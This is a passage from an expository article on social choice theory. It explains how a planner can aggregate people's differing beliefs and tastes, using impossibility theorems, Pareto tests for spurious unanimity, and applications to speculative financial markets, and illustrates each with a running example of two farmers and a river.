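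- The resulting decisions are always Pareto optimal, so the group never chooses a policy when everyone prefers another that is available.

They prove that the only procedures for combining beliefs that meet these assumptions are dictatorial, meaning that they always adopt one person's belief. In the river example, adopting one farmer's belief is not enough to make the planner respect a unanimous preference. With Ana's belief and equal weights, the planner still scores the channel at −2 and rejects it, though both farmers want it.

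The first two assumptions stop the planner from letting people's wants influence the forecast. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, drops both assumptions. He considers a single group with fixed beliefs and tastes, and assumes that the planner and every member satisfy Savage's axioms. If beliefs and tastes are diverse enough, weak forms of the Pareto principle again allow only dictatorship, and a strong form allows no solution.

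Savage's theory does not strictly cover the two-state river example, but in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin reaches the same conclusions for any finite number of states. He uses Anscombe and Aumann's framework, in which policies can lead to lotteries. For two people, the theorem requires only that their beliefs differ and that their tastes are neither identical nor exactly opposed. Ana and Ben meet both conditions, so the planner's options depend on which form of the Pareto principle she accepts.

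| Pareto condition | What it requires | Rankings that satisfy it on the river |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | If both farmers are indifferent, so is the planner | One farmer's ranking, or its exact reverse |
| Weak | If both strictly prefer a policy, so does the planner | One farmer's ranking |
| Strict | If one strictly prefers a policy and the other likes it at least as much, the planner strictly prefers it | None |

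The reverse of Ana's ranking passes the first test because a condition on indifference alone allows negative weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Even dictatorship fails in the last row. Ana is indifferent between Ben's loss and doing nothing, so a planner who copies her is too. But Ben prefers doing nothing, so the strict condition requires the planner to prefer it.

Mongin shows that in larger groups, under the weak condition, the planner must adopt some person's belief if people's tastes are independent, and some person's tastes if their beliefs are independent. One person must dictate both her belief and her tastes only if people's beliefs and tastes are both independent. Beliefs can be independent only if there are at least as many states as people.

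### Adding expected utilities instead

The planner can respect every unanimous preference, and give everyone weight, if she stops insisting on a belief of her own. She evaluates each person's prospects with that person's probabilities and adds the results. This is the *ex ante weighted sum*:

W(f) = Σ_i w_i · E_{p_i}[u_i(f)],

where w_i is person *i*'s weight and E_{p_i} is the average under that person's belief. On the river, with equal weights, the barrier scores 2.2 − 0.2 = 2.0, the channel 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and doing nothing 0. She builds the barrier. She can never go against a unanimous preference, because a policy with a higher expected utility for everyone also has a higher sum.

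If the barrier turns out to be unaffordable, the planner digs the channel, although she knows that this will make the farmers' total utility −2 whatever the weather and that doing nothing would keep it at 0. Her choice violates *statewise dominance*, the rule that a policy is worse than another if its outcome is worse in every state.

In a wet decade, the rule multiplies Ana's utility by 0.8 and Ben's by 0.2, so her gains and losses count four times as much as his. The channel's wet outcome is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.8. In a dry decade the weights are reversed, and the channel is again worth 0.8. Each farmer's losses get the smaller weight because they occur in the state that farmer thought unlikely. It is hard to see why the flooding of Ben's fields should matter less because he did not expect it.

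Mongin clarifies this escape by dropping the requirement that an outcome have the same utility in every state, for the planner and for everyone else. The ex ante weighted sum then satisfies every version of the Pareto principle, whatever people's preferences are. He also shows that, without this requirement, a planner who obeys the principle must use such a sum.

Mongin finds this solution unsatisfactory because such a planner no longer has a definite belief. The identification problem now applies to her choices as well as Ana's.

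The planner might try to recover a belief by asking what she would prefer under a hypothetical forecast, as in the method of Schmeidler, Karni and Vind. Mongin also examines this method, and applies the Pareto principle both to people's actual preferences and to those they would have if they all accepted the same forecast. Under a shared forecast, the planner must give each farmer the same relative weight in both states. The ex ante sum violates this requirement because it weights Ana over Ben four to one in wet decades and Ben over Ana four to one in dry ones.

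Mongin finds that with two people, in each state, either the planner must adopt one person's probability for that state or all three must have the same tastes there. Ana's and Ben's tastes differ in both states, so the planner must again use 0.8 or 0.2. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991) also found very restrictive conditions for a compromise between two people, even with state-dependent utilities. The result is less clear-cut for larger groups, where the planner might have to follow one person's beliefs about some events and another person's tastes in others.

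Chambers and Hayashi (2006), in *Preference aggregation under uncertainty*, trace the conflict to two of Savage's axioms, known as P3 and P4, and argue that each of them separately is incompatible with the strong Pareto principle. The ex ante sum violates both on the river:

- P3 says that the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on the state. The planner prefers the channel's wet outcome to doing nothing if the decade is wet, by 0.8. If the same outcome occurred in a dry decade, it would score 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−4) = −2.8, and she would prefer doing nothing.
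- P4 is the rule that the prize does not affect which event a person would rather bet on. If the planner can spare Ana her loss in only one kind of decade, she chooses wet decades. If she can spare Ben his, she chooses dry ones. She acts as if rain were likely when Ana is at risk and unlikely when Ben is.

The ex ante sum satisfies the sure-thing principle because it evaluates each state separately and adds the results. So the principle, which economists often suspect when Savage's theory gives odd results, is not the cause of the problem here.

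*Aggregation of Bayesian preferences* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2017) gives an example that counts against letting statewise dominance override a unanimous preference. A father can pay for a three-year degree for each of his two children, or for eight years of study, up to a PhD, for whichever child does better in the next school test. Each child is pessimistic and puts their own chance of winning at one in three. The PhD plan is therefore worth about 2.7 expected years to each of them, and both prefer the certain three. Yet the PhD plan provides eight years in total instead of six, whoever wins, so a father who adds up the years must overrule both children.

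Many people would side with the children, perhaps largely because two short degrees seem fairer than a plan that leaves one child with nothing. A father who cared about equality could prefer the short degrees whichever child won the test. He would then respect the children's wishes without violating statewise dominance, so the example may count more against simply adding up years than against dominance.

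Ceron and Vergopoulos propose a compromise. They require the planner to prefer one policy to another only when everyone prefers it and it is also better in every state. With some further assumptions, her score becomes a mixture of the ex ante sum, with weight γ, and expected total utility under a belief of her own, with weight 1 − γ. For the channel this gives

1.6γ − 2(1 − γ) = 3.6γ − 2,

so she prefers the channel to doing nothing if γ is above 5/9. Unless people essentially share a belief, she can follow the Pareto principle in full only by setting γ at 1, and statewise dominance in full only by setting it at 0. The mixture makes the trade-off explicit, but the axioms do not say which value of γ to choose.

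### How much disagreement it takes

Perhaps the farmers agree on the channel only because neither has heard what the other thinks. The planner could then limit the Pareto principle to preferences that are *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows that everyone has them, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. This restriction does not remove the conflict. Chambers and Hayashi (2014), in *Preference Aggregation With Incomplete Information*, prove that the planner can satisfy both the limited principle and a dominance condition like the one above only if people have a common prior (the same belief before they receive any private information).

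Remaining undecided between several probabilities does not help the planner either. Danan and colleagues show that if each person has a single belief and tastes are diverse, a planner who follows unanimity still ends up adopting one person's belief. The planner has more room when each person considers a set of models plausible and prefers one policy to another only if it is better under every model in that set. If these sets overlap, she can give everyone weight, provided that she uses only models that everybody considers plausible.

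Nakamura shows that this opening becomes much narrower if plausibility comes in degrees. In his model, people do not simply rule each probability in or out. Each person has a function c(p), which measures how implausible they find the model *p* and is zero for their most plausible models. The person accepts policy *f* over policy *g* if, under every model *p*,

E_p[u(f)] + c(p) ≥ E_p[u(g)].

c(p) therefore works as a tolerance. Ana still accepts *f* if it does slightly worse than *g* under a model she finds far-fetched.

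Nakamura proves that if tastes are diverse, a planner who respects unanimity must have, at every model, a tolerance at least as large as each person's weight multiplied by that person's tolerance. If her tolerance were lower than Ben's weighted tolerance at some model, he would accept one policy over another and she would not, for some pair of policies that differed only in their effects on him. But the planner's tolerance must be zero at the model she finds most plausible. Everyone with positive weight must then have zero tolerance there too, so they must all share a most plausible model.

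A small change to the river example shows how demanding this is. Let *p* be the probability of a wet decade, and suppose that Ana's tolerance is 10(p − 0.51)² and Ben's is 10(p − 0.49)². Suppose also that the list of outcomes is extended to include arbitrarily good and bad ones, as Nakamura's theorem requires. Neither farmer rules out any probability, and their favourite probabilities differ by only two percentage points. But no probability gives both farmers a tolerance of zero, so the planner has to ignore one of them completely.

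It is questionable whether a planner should have preferences of this kind, since they can violate transitivity. She might accept *f* over *g* and *g* over *h*, but not *f* over *h*. Nakamura acknowledges that this is more controversial for social evaluation than for describing individuals. But the standard alternatives also have problems. Danan and colleagues cite several results showing that when people can rank every pair of policies but are sensitive to unknown probabilities, a planner may be unable to respect unanimity even if everyone has the same beliefs.

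A planner may tolerate small violations of unanimity. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, studies a planner who may go against a unanimous preference only if her own utilities for the two options differ by at most a small amount ε. This condition holds exactly when her utility function is within ε/2 of some weighted sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi's theorem is the special case in which ε is zero.

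Nascimento uses this to show that when tastes are close, the planner can average beliefs without copying anyone's. Suppose that Ana's and Ben's utilities for each outcome differed by at most 0.1, while their beliefs remained 0.8 and 0.2. The planner could adopt Ana's utilities and a probability of 0.5. Her score for any policy would be within 0.05 of the average of the farmers' expected utilities. That average always respects unanimity, so if both farmers preferred one policy to another, she could score the other at most 0.1 higher. The farmers' tastes could still be diverse enough for Mongin's theorem to apply, so a planner who wanted to respect unanimity exactly would have to make one of them a dictator.

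In this solution the planner adopts one farmer's utility function but neither farmer's belief. She could instead average the two utility functions and stay within the same bound.

Nascimento and Nakamura might seem to disagree about whether small differences matter. But Nakamura's theorem is about respecting unanimity exactly, while Nascimento's results are about how badly a planner has to fail. The farmers with favourites of 0.51 and 0.49 illustrate the difference. Their two tolerances add up to

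10(p − 0.51)² + 10(p − 0.49)² = 20(p − 0.5)² + 0.002.

A planner whose tolerance equalled this sum would respect every unanimous preference, but Nakamura's model does not allow this because the sum is never zero. She can instead drop the 0.002, add the farmers' utilities with equal weights, and treat 0.5 as the most plausible probability. She may still refuse a policy that both farmers accept over another, but only if it falls short of her standard by 0.002 or less. By comparison, the barrier is worth 6 in total in a wet decade. To remove the last 0.002, she would have to ignore Ana or Ben, which seems worse than leaving it in place.

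With the original beliefs and tastes, however, the planner can go against a unanimous preference by a large margin. Compare the channel with a hypothetical policy that has a 62 percent chance of giving each farmer a utility of 3 whatever the weather, and a 38 percent chance of reversing the channel's effects, so that Ana loses 4 and Ben gains 2 in a wet decade, and the other way round in a dry one. Each farmer expects a utility of 0.796 from this policy and 0.8 from the channel, so both slightly prefer the channel. But the channel's total is −2, while the other policy's expected total is 0.62 × 6 + 0.38 × (−2) = 2.96. A planner who adds utilities with equal weights must therefore reject the channel, because its total is almost 5 units lower on a scale that runs only from −2 to 6. That difference is too large to ignore, so she needs a reason to think that the farmers' agreement does not bind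 her.

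## Deciding which unanimous preferences should bind

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that a unanimous preference does not bind the planner unless people also agree on the reasons for it. The planner needs reasons to rank one policy above another, and a preference alone does not supply any, because people can prefer a policy on a whim or without having considered some of its effects. So the planner has to look at why people prefer it. But she must not add reasons of her own, because the point of the Pareto principle is to rely on the views of the people concerned.

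If everyone wants something for the same reasons, the planner can adopt those reasons. But Ana wants the channel because she expects rain, and Ben wants it because he expects drought. The planner cannot accept both forecasts, and the Pareto principle contains no rule for choosing between them. The farmers' agreement therefore gives her no reason to dig the channel or to refuse. She refuses because the utilities add up to −2 whether the decade is wet or dry.

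Mongin's own example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. An international organisation will pay for it if the people of the poor country agree. One group expects the bridge to bring in foreign goods and technology that will end the old way of life, and welcomes this. The other group treasures the old way of life and expects the bridge to only make life slightly more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about what it will do.

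A unanimous choice can harm nearly everybody. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, imagine a town divided into N equal groups. Each group benefits from a proposal only in its own state of the world, which it is sure will occur. Everyone therefore supports the proposal, while knowing that it will leave all but one group worse off.

Even a small disagreement can produce such cases. Suppose Ben raised his probability of a wet decade to 0.7, so that both farmers thought rain more likely than drought. The event that the decade is wet and a die roll shows four or less would then have a probability of 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.53, for Ana and about 0.47 for Ben. For any two outcomes that they rank in opposite ways, both would prefer a plan that gives Ana's favourite if the event happens and Ben's favourite if it does not over the reverse plan. Mongin shows that in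 Savage's framework any difference in belief leads to infinitely many agreements of this kind, as long as people rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

### A duel and a pillow

In their 2004 paper, Gilboa and colleagues describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing. If a duellist believes he will win with probability p, fighting is worth p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5 to him, so he wants to fight only if p is above 5/6. Their true chances of winning add up to 1, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. Whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4. Gilboa and colleagues say that society should not use the duellists' agreement to justify the duel, but they do not say that society should stop it.

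Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, retell the story of a $100 bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson over whether a pillow contained natural down. Joe thought the probability was 0.9, and Bob thought it was 0.1. They could settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would then pay $50 for a new one. Each man expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35, but together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on the new pillow.

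Someone might reply that people should be free to do as they like unless they harm others. Brunnermeier and colleagues argue that we should judge the harm by the beliefs of the person who causes it. Joe expects that he will gain $35 and Bob will lose $85, and Bob expects the reverse. Brunnermeier and colleagues call this harm an externality, although one of the three disagrees with using the word so broadly. The harm arises in a similar way, since each farmer expects to gain less than the other loses.

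The pillow bet might still have been worthwhile if Joe and Bob enjoyed it enough. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest that a planner could ask them.

### Conflicting tastes and private information

Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make poor people's lives easier. One group wants the first effect but dislikes the second, because it fears that poor people will demand more political power once they are better off. The other group has the opposite preferences. Each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it dislikes, so both support the bridge. Mongin says this agreement does not bind the planner either.

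Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, object only to agreements that depend on different beliefs. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, both gain by swapping fruit, and neither is mistaken, because tastes cannot be wrong. But if two people bet on the price of oil because one gives a high price a probability of 2/3 and the other 1/3, they cannot both be right. This position is easier to defend than Mongin's broader view, because his would also let the planner ignore the many political compromises that give each side something it wants in return for something it dislikes.

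People can also agree in both their beliefs and their tastes and still mislead the planner. Mongin gives an example with an urn that has few white balls, say 10 percent. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. The planner asks each of them for the probability that they drew an even number of white balls between them, meaning none or two. Both say 10 percent. Anyone who had drawn a black ball would have said 90 percent, so the planner can work out that both drew white and that the number is even, although both people would bet against it.

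Ana and Ben may have good evidence that they have not shared. If they heard each other's forecasts, they would change their minds. The planner should therefore let people compare forecasts before she gives any weight to their agreement.

### Three tests for a proposed change

Suppose the farmers have talked and still disagree. Economists have proposed several tests that the planner can then use to decide whether a change from one policy to another is a real improvement.

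The *no-betting Pareto* test, from the 2014 paper by Gilboa and colleagues, has two conditions. Everyone affected by a change must prefer it under their own belief, and there must be at least one single belief under which they would all gain. To check the second condition, the planner finds the range of probabilities at which each person gains and sees whether the ranges overlap. Ana gains from the channel only if p, the probability of a wet decade, is above 2/3, and Ben only if it is below 1/3. These ranges do not overlap, so the channel fails the test.

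*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter test, *unanimity Pareto*, which requires everyone to gain in expectation under each person's belief. With two people, four expected gains must all be positive. The channel fails this test too, because Ben's expected gain under Ana's belief is −2.8. A policy that passes also gives everyone an expected gain under any weighted average of their beliefs, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities.

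In Brunnermeier and colleagues' *belief-neutral* test, the planner adds up everyone's utilities and compares the expected totals under every weighted average of people's beliefs. One policy is better than another if its expected total is at least as high under all these averages and higher under at least one. In the river example, she checks every probability from 0.2 to 0.8. The channel's total is −2 at all of them, so doing nothing is better. The planner could not reach that conclusion with the other two tests, because they require everyone to want a change, and both farmers prefer the channel.

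Ben does not want the barrier, so it fails the first two tests. Its total is negative under Ben's belief and positive under Ana's, so the belief-neutral test gives no ranking. None of the tests ranks doing nothing above the barrier either.

If Ben's probability were 0.3, he would expect to gain 0.2 from the barrier and 0.2 from the channel, and Ana would still want both. The barrier would then pass all three tests, but the channel would still fail them all.

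The tests can give different results for, say, a channel with a gate that limits the damage. This channel gives Ana 2 and Ben −1 in a wet decade, and Ana −1 and Ben 2 in a dry one. With their original beliefs, each farmer expects to gain 1.4.

| Change from doing nothing | No-betting Pareto | Unanimity Pareto | Belief-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Fails | Fails | Fails (doing nothing is better) |
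| Barrier | Fails | Fails | No ranking |
| Barrier, if Ben's probability were 0.3 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Gated channel | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The gated channel passes the no-betting test because both farmers would each expect to gain 0.5 if they gave a wet decade a probability of 0.5. It fails the unanimity test because Ana expects Ben to lose 0.4, and Ben expects Ana to lose 0.4. Their combined gain is 1 whatever the weather, so refusing to build the channel seems too cautious.

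The belief-neutral test depends on how the planner weights people's utilities, but Brunnermeier and colleagues also offer a version that does not. Under this version, an arrangement is inefficient if, for every model in the range, the planner can find an alternative that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The alternative may differ from model to model. Under Joe's belief, Bob could give Joe $80 and leave the pillow alone. Joe would then be $80 better off instead of $35, and Bob would lose $80 instead of $85. Under Bob's belief, Joe could pay Bob. The bet is therefore inefficient whatever weight the planner gives each man. With this version, the planner can identify an inefficient arrangement but may not know what to replace it with.

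### When the tests give the wrong answer

Brunnermeier and colleagues show that their own test can easily fail to give a ranking. Suppose Bob thought that the pillow had a 0.9 probability of being poisonous, and that getting rid of a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to society. The bet would then have an expected total of $85 under his belief and −$35 under Joe's. In such cases, they advise the planner not to intervene in the market. That advice is less helpful for the barrier, because leaving the river as it is could also be an expensive mistake.

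A different problem with the no-betting test is that the shared model does not have to resemble anyone's beliefs. Suppose somebody points out that digging the channel might uncover gold worth 100 to each farmer. Both farmers give this a probability of zero. But if they both gave it a probability of one half, both would expect to gain from the channel, so the channel now passes the test. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still allow models outside the range of people's beliefs, because when people disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, and all of them might be.

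The planner could require the shared model to match any probabilities on which everyone agrees. That would exclude the gold, but it would also exclude real dangers that everyone had overlooked. The unanimity and belief-neutral tests also miss these dangers, because they use only people's own beliefs and averages of them.

A series of changes can also pass the no-betting test one at a time and still add up to a bet. Consider two hypothetical projects whose effects add together:

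| Project | If wet (Ana, Ben) | If dry (Ana, Ben) | Both gain if p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, −1 | −7, 3 | 0.70 and 0.75 |
| Second | 3, −7 | −1, 3 | 0.25 and 0.30 |
| Both together | 6, −8 | −8, 6 | No such p |

Both farmers want each project, and each project passes the test. Together the projects leave the farmers worse off by 2 in total whatever the weather, as the channel does. This happens because the planner uses one model to justify the first project and a different model to justify the second. She can avoid this by testing the whole plan as well as its parts. The other two tests do not have this problem because they use the same set of models for every comparison.

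One can also check the second part of the no-betting test without looking for a model. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a model under which everyone gains exists exactly when, for every way of weighting people's utilities, the weighted total rises in at least one state. Their proof uses a game in which one player chooses a state, an opponent chooses a person, and the first player wins whatever that person gains in that state. A model under which everyone gains is a random way of choosing states that gives the first player a positive average, whomever the opponent picks. By the minimax theorem, one exists exactly when, for every random way of choosing people, some state gives the first player a positive average. The probabilities of choosing each person are the weights on their utilities.

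A planner can therefore reject a policy using a single set of weights. With equal weights, the channel lowers the total in both states, so no shared forecast could justify it to both farmers.

### The case for following people's own preferences

All three tests can lead the planner to disregard something that everyone wants. Ben knows the channel might flood his fields and has accepted the risk. It is not obvious that the planner is entitled to overrule him, especially when she has no better forecast.

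It helps to separate what people prefer from what they decide, as Mongin does when he contrasts the Pareto principle with democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions get their legitimacy from the people. He thinks that conflicting reasons cause some difficulty for democratic sovereignty, but probably not enough to call it into question. If Ana and Ben formally vote for the channel, a planner who works for them may have to dig it because they have the right to decide, even though their agreement is spurious. She could still tell them that it is a bad policy. If nobody has voted and she has to judge which policy is best, she can't conclude that it is the channel just because both like it.

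Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their test is paternalistic, but they limit it in two ways. They use it to find losses that arise from disagreement within a group, so it does not apply to one person who puts too much money into a single company's shares. They also intend it only for cases where the planner knows that psychological biases have distorted some people's beliefs. She can sometimes learn this by ruling out other explanations. For example, they cite evidence that people tend to invest in companies close to their own line of work and lose money by doing so. People who wanted to reduce their risks would invest elsewhere, and people with inside knowledge would make money, so overconfidence is a more likely explanation.

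A more technical defence of following people's preferences is that the planner's ranking can otherwise depend on how much detail the planner includes. *Ex ante aggregation* combines people's expected utilities directly, as the ex ante sum does. *Ex post aggregation* combines beliefs and utilities separately, then calculates an expected utility from the results. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003), in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, show that ex post aggregation can reverse its ranking each time the planner describes the same problem in more detail, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

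The channel can illustrate this if the planner gives the two farmers equal weight, both when combining their beliefs and when combining their utilities. If she ignores the weather and treats "the channel is dug" as a single outcome, that outcome is worth 0.8 to each farmer, so the total is 1.6 and she approves the channel. If she distinguishes wet weather from dry, the total is −2 and she rejects it.

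Now suppose that a flood might leave fertile silt on Ben's land. His utility of −4 for the channel in a wet decade was really an average of 4 with silt and −12 without, which he considers equally likely. Ana is certain that a wet decade would bring silt, although it makes no difference to her own utility. When the planner averages their beliefs, she gets a probability of 0.45 for wet with silt, 0.05 for wet without silt and 0.5 for dry. The channel's expected total is now

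0.45 × (2 + 4) + 0.05 × (2 − 12) + 0.5 × (−2) = 1.2,

so she approves it again.

| What the planner distinguishes | Ex ante sum | Beliefs and utilities averaged separately |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the channel is dug | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Wet or dry | 1.6 | −2 |
| Wet with silt, wet without silt, or dry | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The result of the no-betting test also changes from row to row. The channel passes in the first row, where the farmers have nothing to disagree about, and fails in the second. It passes in the third because both farmers would gain if a wet decade with silt were certain.

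*The Instability of Robust Aggregation* (Hild 2001) extends this objection to rules that also consider how each person would judge a policy with somebody else's beliefs, as the planner does in the unanimity test. Hild proves that such a rule can be stable only if it reduces to ex ante aggregation, and that under conditions such as Pareto optimality the group's choice can keep reversing forever. He acknowledges that ex ante aggregation has its own difficulty, the impossibility theorem from the previous section.

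This is a serious objection to calling the farmers' agreement spurious once and for all, because an agreement is spurious only relative to a description of the problem, and there may always be a finer one. But each reversal in the river example happened because the planner learned something relevant about why the farmers disagreed. The ex ante sum stays at 1.6 because it does not use that information. A planner who uses one of the other methods should look for further disagreements that could change her answer, and be more confident when she has looked hard and found none.

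*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* presents another argument for leaving people alone. It sets out three conditions for a consistent regulator:

- She does not object to trades between people with identical beliefs.
- If she does not object to several unrelated trades, all with identical beliefs, she does not object to the same trades together.
- If she does not object to two unrelated trades together, she does not object to either of them alone.

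The only policy that meets all three conditions is to allow every trade.

The third condition is the questionable one. Suppose a new road would be worth 3 to each farmer whatever the weather. Together, the road and the channel would give Ana 5 and Ben −1 in a wet decade, and the reverse in a dry one. This package passes all three tests when the planner compares it with doing nothing, so the third condition would require her to accept the channel alone. But the package passes only because the road makes up for the channel's damage. If she compares it with building just the road, it fails every test, since it adds only the channel. She can avoid the mistake by comparing a package with its separate parts whenever people could have one part without the other.

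### What this means for financial markets

Economists have applied these ideas mainly to speculation. Economics textbooks recommend *complete markets*, in which people can trade on every possible event, because nobody can then gain further without someone else losing. But these gains and losses are the ones people expect under their own beliefs, and much of the trade in these markets may be betting.

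Gilboa and colleagues prove that pure bets over money never pass their test. Suppose people start with fixed sums, agree to exchange money depending on what happens, and do not enjoy risk for its own sake. Everyone can gain under one shared model only if each person's expected holding rises under that model. The total expected holding would then rise too, which is impossible because the bet only moves money between people.

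The test does allow people to share risks. In one of their examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that will either make $10 million or lose the initial $1 million. She gives success a probability of 0.9 but will not risk her own money. Barry, an investor, gives it only 0.3. He puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit and expects to make 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million. Although they disagree about the odds, both would want the deal under either forecast.

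A regulator could use the test without knowing what traders believe. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that the parties to a large deal could present a single forecast under which none of them loses. The regulator would specify how risk-averse each kind of institution should be, with pension funds more cautious than hedge funds. Gilboa and colleagues think the case for such rules is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money.

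Blume and colleagues use simulations to estimate how much people might gain from restrictions on trade. In their model, two types of people receive one-third and two-thirds of a fixed total income, and which type gets more is random each period. If everyone knew the true probabilities, they would use complete markets to insure one another. But suppose each type has a 50 percent chance of being the poorer one, and one type believes its chance is 55 percent. That type makes losing bets. After 100 periods its average consumption has fallen from 0.493 to 0.432 of the total, and it eventually loses almost everything. Its loss of welfare is equivalent to a permanent 6.45 percent cut in consumption. Throughout, it blames bad luck and expects to end up with all of society's income.

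They then compare complete markets with three restricted alternatives. The first lets people save and borrow only through risk-free bonds. The second limits borrowing to two years' average income, and the third taxes transactions and returns the revenue in equal shares. For each arrangement, they look for the lowest true welfare that either type could have when people's beliefs and the true probability all lie between 0.45 and 0.55.

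| Market | Lowest welfare | Gain over complete markets, as a permanent rise in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −2.545 | – |
| Bonds only | −2.084 | 22.1% |
| Borrowing limit | −2.121 | 20.0% |
| Transaction tax | −2.234 | about 14% |

The best borrowing limit in their example is 36 percent of average annual income. People with the same beliefs would borrow up to 33 percent to even out their incomes, so the limit leaves room for this insurance and very little other borrowing.

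These large gains come from comparing the worst cases, which Blume and colleagues chose to show how badly complete markets can perform. If the true probability is 0.5 and everyone's belief is within one percentage point of it, complete markets do better than bonds. Over more than half of the wider range of beliefs, replacing complete markets with bonds and a tight borrowing limit helps one type and hurts the other.

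The model also leaves out some benefits of speculation because it assumes that the restrictions cannot change the total amount to be shared. Brunnermeier and colleagues point out that people who expect to profit from their opinions have more reason to gather information, which can help others insure themselves. Overoptimistic buyers can also keep a market going when trade would otherwise stop because sellers know more than buyers.

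Even a ban on pure bets might not benefit everyone. Blume and colleagues consider an example with two possible states and two people, one who gives the first state a probability of 0.6 and one who gives it 0.4. If they can bet, each consumes 0.6 of the total in the state they think more likely and 0.4 in the other. Splitting everything equally would be better for both only if the true probability is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Outside that range, the ban would make the better forecaster worse off. A planner who does not know the true probability therefore cannot tell whether the ban would harm anyone.

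## When averaging both beliefs and utilities is justified

A planner who averages people's beliefs and adds up their utilities can compare any two policies, which the three tests in the previous section often cannot do. In their 2004 paper, Gilboa and colleagues derive this rule from a weak form of the Pareto principle that applies only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the policies' results.

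A policy is called a lottery if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its results. A policy with a fixed 20 percent chance of causing Ben's loss is a lottery, but a policy that causes his loss if the decade is wet is not, because Ana gives that result a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.2. The *restricted Pareto condition* requires the planner to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is. The first step in the proof with two bets compared these two policies. The restricted condition doesn't cover that comparison because the second policy is not a lottery, so the planner no longer has to adopt one farmer's belief.

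Suppose that everyone, including the planner, maximises subjective expected utility. Gilboa and colleagues prove that the planner meets the condition exactly when

p_0(E) = Σ_i v_i p_i(E) for every event *E*, with Σ_i v_i = 1, and

u_0(x) = Σ_i w_i u_i(x) for every outcome *x*, apart from a constant.

Here v_i is the weight on person *i*'s belief and w_i is the weight on their utility. The second equation is Harsanyi's result. The first equation is more surprising because the condition applies only where people agree, yet it restricts what the planner may believe about everything they dispute.

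Gilboa and colleagues also welcome the theorem for a political reason. If nobody could combine the preferences of a whole society, a ruling party might feel excused from trying to represent the people who voted against it. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorems don't excuse this, because those theorems rely on a form of the Pareto principle that we should not accept.

### How the proof works

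The proof assumes that people can divide any event into parts as small as they like. In the river example, we can satisfy this assumption by adding a spinner that stops at a random point on a dial. The argument has four steps.

1. If everyone gives an event a probability of 1/2, so must the planner. Take two outcomes that she does not value equally. One policy yields the better outcome if the event happens and the worse one if it does not, and another policy does the reverse. Everyone else sees an even chance of each outcome either way and is indifferent. The planner must be indifferent too, so she must also give the event a probability of 1/2.

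2. The planner's probability for an event can depend only on other people's probabilities for it. Suppose Ana gives both *E* and *F* a probability of 0.3 and Ben gives both 0.7, but the planner gives *E* 0.4 and *F* 0.6. For "not *E*", Ana's probability is then 0.7, Ben's 0.3 and the planner's 0.6. By a theorem of the mathematician Lyapunov, there is some event that each of the three considers exactly halfway in probability between *F* and "not *E*". Ana and Ben both give that event 0.5, but the planner gives it 0.6, which the first step rules out.

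3. Lyapunov's theorem works for any fraction, not just halfway. If everyone puts an event a third of the way between two others, the planner must do the same. Her probability is therefore a weighted sum of the others' probabilities. Everyone gives a certain event a probability of 1, so the weights add up to 1.

4. Because the weights add up to 1, the planner accepts any probability that everyone else shares. People also share enough probabilities, such as those of the spinner, to build every lottery in Harsanyi's theorem. That theorem then gives the weighted sum of utilities.

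If Ana and Ben disagree only about the weather, the restriction on beliefs doesn't limit what the planner can believe. Suppose she offers a prize with chance *a* if the decade is wet and chance *b* if it is dry. Ana's probability of winning is 0.8a + 0.2b and Ben's is 0.2a + 0.8b, and these are equal only if *a* equals *b*. The weather then doesn't affect the chance of winning, so anyone would agree with them, whatever they thought about the weather. The theorem therefore allows the planner to give a wet decade any probability. She could choose 0.95, for example, by giving Ana's belief a weight of 1.25 and Ben's a weight of −0.25.

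The restriction starts to matter when the farmers disagree about two things, as they did when Ana was sure that a flood would bring silt and Ben was not.

| State | Ana's probability | Ben's probability | Average | Chance of a prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet with silt | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 60% |
| Wet without silt | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Dry | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 70% |

Ana's probability of winning this prize is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.62, and Ben's is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62. Both are indifferent between this offer and a flat 62 percent chance of the same prize, so the planner must be indifferent too. If she assigns probability 0.5 to a dry decade, she must assign 0.45 and 0.05 to the other two states. If she assigned them 0.4 and 0.1 instead, her probability of winning would be 0.59, and she would prefer the flat 62 percent chance.

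### Choosing the weights

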